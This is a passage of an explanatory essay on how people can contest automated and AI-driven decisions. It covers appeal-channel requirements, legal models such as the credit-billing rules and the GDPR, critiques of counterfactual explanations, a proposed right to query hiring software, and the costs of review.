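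Suppose the first system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and a second system that reviews those decisions is also wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second would repeat about 10 of the first one's mistakes. If it repeated 60, most of the people with a good objection would lose again. They would also have a second decision against them, which a court or a journalist might take for independent confirmation.

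Buying the second model from another company doesn't solve this if both models use the same evidence. In Marta's case, both would have a record of a phone more than 50 metres from the door. A useful AI reviewer would need her photographs and explanation, and should reach its own conclusion before it receives the first system's score. The same precautions help human reviewers.

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that handles private disputes, began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with construction disputes argued only in writing. Both sides have to agree to use it. The system analyses their claims and evidence and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and signs.

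Construction companies that choose the process together are in a better position than a driver who has to accept the platform's procedure. The AI arbitrator also isn't reviewing another AI system's decision, so the problem of shared errors doesn't arise in the same way. But the human arbitrator starts with a finished draft, and it would be useful to know how often arbitrators change the result. If they rarely do, it could mean that the system is excellent or that they have stopped checking.

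Some reasons for wanting a human reviewer have nothing to do with accuracy. In a British survey that the ICO cites, 91% of adults were concerned about computers making important decisions about them without human input. In *Osborn*, Lord Reed argued that a hearing shows respect for the person and restrains the people in power. An AI reviewer might accept Marta's photographs and reopen her account within a minute, and she would probably be happy with that. But if it refused, nobody at the platform would have had to justify the closure to her.

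A deployer could therefore let an AI system grant appeals but not refuse them. Suppose 1,000 people object and 400 are right. If the AI system correctly grants 300 of those appeals and no others, those 300 people get a quick remedy and human reviewers have 700 cases to read instead of 1,000. The deployer would have to watch for fraudsters who learn which explanations the system accepts. It should also leave the AI system's opinion out of the remaining files, because reviewers who know the system declined to grant an appeal may be less willing to grant it themselves.

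## What would a working channel have to provide?

Even an excellent reviewer can't help someone who never learns of the decision, or who wins months after running out of money. The failures in Michigan, Idaho and Australia, and at Meta, suggest eleven requirements for a channel that can change a result.

| Requirement | What the deployer has to provide | A failure it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message that software influenced the decision, with instructions for objecting | iTutorGroup's applicants could not tell an age filter from an ordinary rejection |
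| Usable reasons | The facts and the rule that decided the case | Meta named a policy but not the post that broke it |
| Evidence | The person's data, the version of the system that decided, and a way to check the result | Idaho kept its scoring booklet out of hearings |
| Reachable contact | A person who accepts objections, even from people without an account | Some locked-out users could reach only chatbots |
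| Independent decider | Someone who did not make the decision and can reverse it | Idaho's hearing officers could not change a budget |
| Deadlines | A time limit for every stage | A DJ in Calgary had waited about 130 days for Meta's answer |
| Suspensive effect | A pause where the harm would be hard to undo | Michigan demanded repayments before dealing with appeals |
| Remedy | Reversal, and compensation for losses in the meantime | People wrongly accused in Michigan waited nearly nine years for a settlement |
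| Protection from retaliation | No penalty for objecting | Departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares unless they agreed not to criticise the company |
| Collective complaints | A way for groups to object together and obtain group figures | No single applicant can see that software favours the young |
| Correction of the rule | A change for everyone the same fault affects | Australia dropped individual Robodebt claims but kept averaging incomes |

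A notice that AI was used can be short. *Contestability*, the Digital Transformation Agency's guidance for Australian government bodies, advises agencies to tell people, beforehand or when the agency acts, that an AI system materially influenced the action, which review rights they have and how to use them. An agency also needs someone who can answer a court's questions about what the system did, so if it buys its software, it may have to require the supplier's help in the contract.

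A working channel has to provide more than a link to an appeal form. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who appealed knew that they could but had no instructions. Among those who did not appeal, some did not know how and others expected no reply. Better instructions would help people who don't know how to appeal, but only a record of prompt answers is likely to persuade people who expect to be ignored.

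### Earlier designs for complaints

People had to solve many of these problems before AI systems were common. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set criteria for complaint procedures outside the courts. According to a summary of Guiding Principle 31 by Shift, a non-profit that works on the principles, a procedure should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of continuous learning. A company's own procedure should also be based on dialogue with the people concerned. The criteria grew out of five pilot projects, according to Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms*.

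A "predictable" channel has "a clear and known procedure with an indicative time frame for each stage", according to the text reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 31*. A company could satisfy that with a time frame of a year, and the principles don't legally bind it. Under the UN's commentary, a company cannot legitimately be both the subject of a complaint and the only judge of it, so an independent third party should rule if dialogue fails. Meta's internal appeals don't meet that standard, while the dispute bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act come closer.

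*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on contesting AI systems and proposes a framework of five features and six working practices. The features are built-in safeguards, direct control over automated decisions, explanations, requests for human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. The practices range from the first business plan to monitoring after launch, and include debates in which affected people can challenge how developers represent them in data.

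At Marta's platform, a driver who knew the tower block could have objected to the 50-metre limit before anyone lost an account over it. Alfrink and colleagues also suggest running decisions through a second, independent system and sending disagreements to a person, which would catch some mistakes even if nobody objected. They present the framework as a starting point that still needs testing in real settings.

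*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) turns similar ideas into a score between 0 and 1 that combines eight properties. These include traceability, safeguards against retaliation, and ease of use, which covers things such as fee waivers and help in several languages. A deployer could use the list to find gaps, but the total can mislead. If all eight properties counted equally, a system with full marks on seven and no way for affected people to object would score 0.875, even though it should fail.

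### Fixed rules or a general right?

Legislators can spell out the procedure for contesting a decision or just declare that people may contest it. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, call the first a contestation rule and the second a contestation standard. They also distinguish laws that only set up a procedure from laws that also establish substantive rights, meaning grounds on which a challenge should succeed. Four existing laws illustrate the combinations.

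| | Mainly procedure | Procedure tied to substantive rights |
|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | US removal procedure for online copyright disputes | US procedure for credit card billing errors |
| Details left open | GDPR right to contest automated decisions | EU "right to be forgotten" in search results |

The credit card law is a useful model for AI decisions. A customer has 60 days after the company sends a bill to report an error in writing. The company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. Until then, the customer does not have to pay the disputed amount, and the company may not report it as overdue. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to contest a decision but leaves the company to design the process.

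Kaminski and Urban argue that the United States should have an individual right to contest AI decisions alongside the system-wide regulation that American proposals tend to favour. Fixed rules suit notice and deadlines, because a company can't easily dispute the meaning of "30 days". An open standard makes more sense for deciding how much evidence justifies a reversal, because it is harder to write one rule in advance that covers both a refused loan and a closed account.

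Suspensive effect, which pauses a decision during review, also needs some flexibility. Suppose 1,000 drivers object to account closures, 300 of them are honest, the other 700 are thieves, and a review takes two weeks. If the closures take effect immediately and each honest driver loses $800, the mistakes cost drivers $240,000. If the accounts stay open and each thief takes another $150 of goods, the pause costs $105,000. At $500 per thief, the pause would cost $350,000 and no longer look worthwhile. The platform could reduce both losses by letting drivers keep delivering low-value parcels if they photograph each delivery.

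### Why an explanation may give no grounds

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Companies favor them because they are cheap to produce and don't reveal how the model works. Huang and Grote give several reasons to doubt that these explanations would help someone contest a decision.

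Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, so the deployer can choose a harmless one and leave out race. Testing one trait at a time can also miss discrimination. A system that rejects a Black woman might also reject an otherwise identical white woman or Black man, but accept an otherwise identical white man. With five such yes-or-no traits, there are 31 combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

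Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find mistakes in a file. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about her savings would not reveal the mistake, but she could spot it immediately if the bank showed her the recorded ratio.

Other errors take expert knowledge to recognise. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he eats a vegan diet, which can cause iron deficiency. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case causes excess iron. An explanation of the prediction helps him only if he, or someone assisting him, knows why the usual pattern doesn't apply.

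#### What the formal definitions add

Freiesleben and colleagues show mathematically that common explanation methods can reveal an error among cases similar to a person's without showing that the decision about that person was wrong. Suppose one of two almost identical applicants is accepted and the other is rejected. If similar people should be treated alike, one decision must be wrong, but it could be the acceptance. The difference may also be justified, as when a bank lends to an 18-year-old and refuses a 17-year-old.

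Their definitions separate the truth, the decision the facts justify, and the decision the deployer actually made. In the case of an account closure for fraud, let *y* = 1 if the driver committed fraud and 0 if not. Let *x* be the true facts about the driver's deliveries and *p(x)* the true probability of fraud given those facts. The platform has only recorded facts *z* and a model's estimate *q(z)*. With a threshold *τ*:

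- the truth supports closing the account if *y* = 1;
- the facts justify closing it if *p(x)* > *τ*;
- the platform actually closes it if *q(z)* > *τ*.

A decision to close an honest driver's account is "normatively contestable". If the platform closes an account when *p(x)* is below the threshold, the decision is "epistemically contestable", meaning it does not follow from the facts. An honest driver whose true records look suspicious can raise only the normative objection. That driver needs to present something new, because correcting the data or software will not help.

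According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision under the deployer's own standards. The simplest is evidence of a factual error, such as a wrong phone location, that changes the result when corrected. To find such an error, people need to see their data and test corrected values.

New facts can also outweigh the old ones. A student accused of cheating might submit handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and Marta her doorstep photographs. The paper proves that, for an ideal model, using additional information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. A real reviewer can still misread a photograph or accept a forged one, which is a reason to check evidence rather than refuse to look at it.

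The least familiar kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the platform trains 100 models that perform equally well in tests, and 70 would close Marta's account while 30 would keep it open. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about what her data justify, so if the data are accurate, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. That is a strong reason to review the decision, but a weaker reason to reverse it automatically, since the 70 may be right.

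The two papers differ partly because they address different errors. Freiesleben and colleagues concentrate on accuracy and leave discrimination aside. Huang and Grote accept that "you would have been interviewed if you were white" can be grounds for objecting, even if it doesn't show whether the applicant would have done the job well.

### Testing the system with changed inputs

If a company's chosen counterfactual can hide the problem, people could choose their own. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a right of "counterfactual interrogation". After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system, change details of the case up to 50 times and see how the score moves. The company would not have to disclose its code or training data.

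Stewart's example is a 58-year-old engineer whom hiring software rejects with a score of 0.42, when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes one detail at a time:

| Change to the application | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| A Hispanic woman's name to an English-sounding man's name | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| Older programming technologies to newer ones | 0.69 |

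A rejected applicant could appeal if a change that ought to be irrelevant turned her rejection into an acceptance. She could also appeal if such a change moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or by less if she was near the pass mark, or if at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the difference. If it had deleted the version of the software that rejected her, the presumption would be in her favour.

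The example also shows why a person needs to judge the results. An employer may have a good reason to prefer newer programming technologies. An application that combines a 2011 graduation with 25 years of experience is also unusual, so the software may be reacting to that combination rather than to age. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes should be irrelevant, and wants regulators to set standard tests for each field.

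Fifty queries are enough to test every combination of five yes-or-no traits, but six traits would need 63. Many people also wouldn't know what to test. Huang and Grote, who propose a similar right to repeated queries, suggest providing case workers with legal, technical and subject knowledge. A case worker might have told Yaojun to test the effect of his blood disorder. Stewart proposes running standard tests automatically and funding public services for harder cases.

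Companies could cheat by making the software behave well only during tests, as some carmakers did with exhaust emissions. A regulator would make this riskier by running unannounced checks, testing unusual changes, and comparing the results with live decisions.

#### The evidence from 168 legal cases

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among the finished cases, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. The quality of the company's explanation made little difference.

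These figures don't show that more access would cause more people to win. Lawyers prefer strong cases, and judges may be readier to order disclosure in them, as Stewart acknowledges. The measure also partly captures how strong a case already was, because in doubtful cases Stewart recorded "partial access" if the people suing could make a specific, testable claim and "none" if their claim stayed general. One person coded all the cases, and a case about LinkedIn salary estimates appears among those with access in the text but among those without it in the case list.

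The six cases against online platforms are even less convincing. Stewart records that courts fully examined the algorithms and then rejected the claims because of Section 230, the US law that protects platforms. But in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), one of the six, the Supreme Court ruled before any evidence had been gathered and did not rely on Section 230. The study is useful for seeing where cases get stuck, but fairness is a stronger reason to let people test a decision, because someone who has to prove an error needs a way to look for it.

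### Do better appeals feel fairer?

A better appeal form may not make people feel fairly treated. In a large online experiment in 2020, reported in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios compared several ways to appeal a moderation decision with having no appeal. None of the designs improved people's views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their feeling of control.

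The result is surprising because research on fair procedures has long found that people value the chance to tell their story. *AppealMod* (2023) notes that participants who could add an explanation used it to defend their behaviour, give context or question the platform's policies. Some also objected to automation itself, and a form for correcting a single decision can't settle that objection. Writing into a box may feel different from being heard, as some users in other research described appealing as "speaking into a void".

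In a follow-up study, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues designed appeals with people from communities that had experienced trouble with moderation. The participants wanted representation, better communication with decision-makers, and more compassion. Alfrink and colleagues draw on this work in recommending live conversations with decision-makers and representation by third parties.

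The experiment is a reason to fund reviewers before the appeal form. An appeals channel that restores 10,000 wrongly closed accounts is worth having even if its users still dislike the company.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose Stewart's engineer applies to an employer that meets all eleven requirements. The 30 days to ask for a test and the two days for a response come from Stewart, and the other limits are invented.

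| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| With the rejection | The employer sends her the score, the pass mark, the facts the software used and the name of a contact |
| 30 days | She asks for a test |
| 2 days after her request | The employer tests the version that rejected her and sends the results in plain language |
| 14 days after the results | She objects, and can add evidence such as a recent project |
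| 1 day after her objection | The employer acknowledges it and reserves an interview place |
| 10 days after her objection | A recruiter who did not handle her application, and does not see the score, decides and gives reasons |
| 7 days after a success | She gets an interview or, if the job has gone, compensation for the lost chance |
| 30 days after a refusal | She can go to an outside body, which has 60 days to decide |
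| 90 days after a success | The employer checks whether the same fault affected others, contacts them and changes the rule |

If she asks for the test on day 3 and objects on day 8, she gets a decision by day 18 and an interview by day 25. If she and the employer take all the time they are allowed, the decision comes on day 56, by which time somebody else may have the job. Prompt notice and simple instructions therefore matter as much as a fast reviewer.

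Suspending recruitment for every objection would be unfair to the other candidates. Reserving interview places is a reasonable compromise. If the employer rejects 2,000 applicants, 2% object and a quarter of the objections succeed, it has the burden of interviewing ten more people, though it should have interviewed them anyway.

Correcting the rule takes more than deleting the graduation year, because software can still infer her age from "25 years of experience" or the names of old technologies. The employer would have to compare how often equally qualified older and younger applicants pass, then test again after the change. It should also promise not to mark her as a troublemaker in its records, since she may apply there again.

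### What changes for an outsider

Marta's neighbour receives no decision and has no account, so the platform has to give notice another way. It could put a card through the door when it adds a fraud warning to the address. The contact must accept a letter or web form without an order number, and should ask for only enough proof to show that the person lives there.

The neighbour needs to know what the warning is and why it exists, but shouldn't receive drivers' names or other customers' orders. The platform can hide the warning with little downside while somebody checks the facts. A full remedy would include telling the drivers who saw the warning that it was wrong, because deleting it doesn't change what they believe.

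A company cannot notify people individually when it doesn't know whom it affects. Clearview AI, for example, could not write to everyone in its billions of photographs. In such cases, it is more realistic to provide a public register of systems, a search that anyone can request, and organisations that can complain on other people's behalf.

Designers also tend to forget people who report a problem rather than appeal a penalty. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) notes that little research exists on whether people who flag posts feel they have a say. Someone who reports a threat, like the journalist in Meta's Oversight Board case, needs an explanation and a second review when the platform does nothing.

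### What changes for a union

A union needs figures that cover drivers as a group. If 12% of drivers who deliver to tower blocks lost their accounts in a year, compared with 2% of other drivers, the union would have good reason to examine the 50-metre limit, but Marta's file contains neither number. The union also needs to know how many decisions are reversed, and it needs an expert to read the data and time to respond before the platform changes the model.

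For a union, suspensive effect means being able to delay a system's introduction, as German works councils sometimes can. The remedy is a new rule and a review of the accounts the platform closed under the old one. Protection from retaliation has to cover the union's representatives as well as the drivers whose cases it uses.

Drivers should still be able to appeal individually, because a union might accept the location limit in return for higher pay. That trade could be good for most members but terrible for Marta. People without a union can still benefit from one another's cases. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing appeals so that others can compare their treatment and find people with the same problem.

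### Costs and delay

Stewart estimates that 200 million Americans use credit, that they dispute about 8 million credit-report entries a year, and that each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. That would be $40 million to $80 million a year, or 20 to 40 cents per credit user. The paper gives no source for these figures, and checking a debt is simpler than judging whether an engineer deserves an interview. The total is also low because few people file disputes. If a lender made reviews easier to request and the share of refused applicants using them rose from 2% to 20%, its review costs would rise tenfold.

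Expert help costs more. A case worker who costs $80,000 a year and handles 400 cases in that time adds $200 to the cost of each case. That is reasonable when someone has lost a job or home care, but far too much for a refused refund.

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover an error throughout a system and save money later. If one fault produces 400 wrong closures a year and each review costs $30, leaving the fault in place costs $12,000 a year in reviews alone. The Australian government paid heavily for keeping its Robodebt method after losing individual cases. A deployer saves this money only if somebody corrects the rule, rather than treating every successful objection as an exception.

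People can also object just to gain time. A landlord might worry that a tenant who owes rent will dispute every automated notice. Short review deadlines limit how much time an objection gains, and the pause can exclude cases where waiting would endanger someone. For instance, a platform can hide suspected child abuse material immediately and review the account closure within two days.

### Trade secrets and fraudsters

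Most objections don't require a company's source code. Marta needs her location records, the limit and the result of a corrected calculation. For information that really is sensitive, Alfrink and colleagues suggest having a trusted intermediary inspect it on her behalf. The EU's Court of Justice already sends such disputes to an authority or court, which decides what the person may see.

Letting people query a system has risks. Huang and Grote warn that enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information, so the number of queries has to be limited, although a lower limit makes mistakes harder to find. They add that privileged people are better placed to learn what the system rewards and adjust their behaviour.

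Stewart argues that 50 queries are far too few to map a model with many inputs. That is plausible for a hiring model but not for a simple distance limit. A dishonest driver who knows the limit is below 1,024 metres can find it to the nearest metre with ten yes-or-no answers, because each answer halves the remaining range. Stewart compares the proposal with fair-housing tests, which have used matched applicants to look for discrimination in the United States since 1968, apparently without widespread gaming. But a thief trying to avoid detection has more reason to game the system than most people seeking a home, who want the landlord to treat them fairly.

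For fraud detection, Stewart would therefore restrict access to licensed representatives, sometimes after a delay. Marta could not run the tests herself, but a lawyer or union expert could run them for her. Without revealing how far from a door a thief can safely stand, the representative could then tell her that phone errors at one building caused the closure. The platform would still have to show her the 11 deliveries.

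### Complaints written by AI

Writing a complaint used to take enough effort to discourage some people with weak claims and many with good ones. AI has removed much of that effort, which can quickly increase the workload, as the Norwegian and Irish data-protection authorities found. Suppose an office that can handle 1,000 cases a month starts receiving 1,450, an increase as large as Ireland's in 2025. After a year it has 5,400 unanswered cases, and a new complainant waits more than five months.

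More complaints do not necessarily mean more bad complaints, since some come from people who could not have written one before. The Norwegian and Irish figures don't show how many complaints were unfounded.

*AppealMod* tested deliberately making appeals take more effort, by asking banned Reddit users for more information before a volunteer moderator read their appeal. In a four-month trial, moderators had to review only about 30% of the appeals that users started, yet they granted roughly as many as in a comparison group. Most of the users who gave up would apparently have lost their appeals anyway.

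That result may not last now that a chatbot can answer the extra questions in seconds. It also comes from people banned from an online community, and may not apply to benefits claims, where a sick person who gives up on a form may have an excellent case. A better filter would require evidence relevant to the decision, such as a payslip, a delivery photograph or the date of a phone call, with help for people who struggle to provide it. Chatbots can invent documents too, so someone would need to check the decisive ones against other records.

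The office can also combine complaints. If 500 drivers object to the same 50-metre limit, one reviewer can decide whether the limit is sound and apply that decision to all 500. An AI system that is allowed to grant clear appeals, but not to refuse any, would shorten the queue further. Both methods work better than making the form longer.

### How much procedure for which decision?

Stewart would give full testing rights in criminal justice, healthcare, employment, housing and credit. People contesting content moderation, insurance or education decisions would get limited access or a representative, while recommendations and advertising would require only published group figures. Sorting by field is simple, but a decision's field doesn't always match how serious the loss is. Camille Hanson would get only limited access or a representative to contest the account closures that threatened her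 business, because they were content moderation. A wealthy customer refused a higher card limit would get full testing rights, because that decision concerns credit.

The size of the loss and whether anyone can undo it are better guides, and US courts have used them for decades. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on while they waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. It told judges to weigh what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the public interest, including the cost.

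Suppose 10% of a platform's decisions are wrong and a $30 review would catch half of the errors. If a driver stands to lose $2,000, a review prevents an average loss of $100, which is more than it costs. For a $5 refund, the same review prevents an average loss of only 25 cents. A refund decision needs a clear reason, a quick reply and a way to correct an obvious mistake, whereas an account closure that ends someone's income needs all eleven requirements.

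The platform shouldn't be the only one to do this calculation, because it pays the $30 and the driver loses the $2,000. It might also put a decision in the wrong group because it doesn't know what is at stake for the user. If the form included the question "What will happen to you if this decision stands?", a user could explain that she also relied on her closed hobby account to find customers.

Small losses can also add up. If a faulty rule denies a million people a $5 refund, it makes no economic sense to review each refusal, but it does make sense to review a single complaint on behalf of everyone affected.
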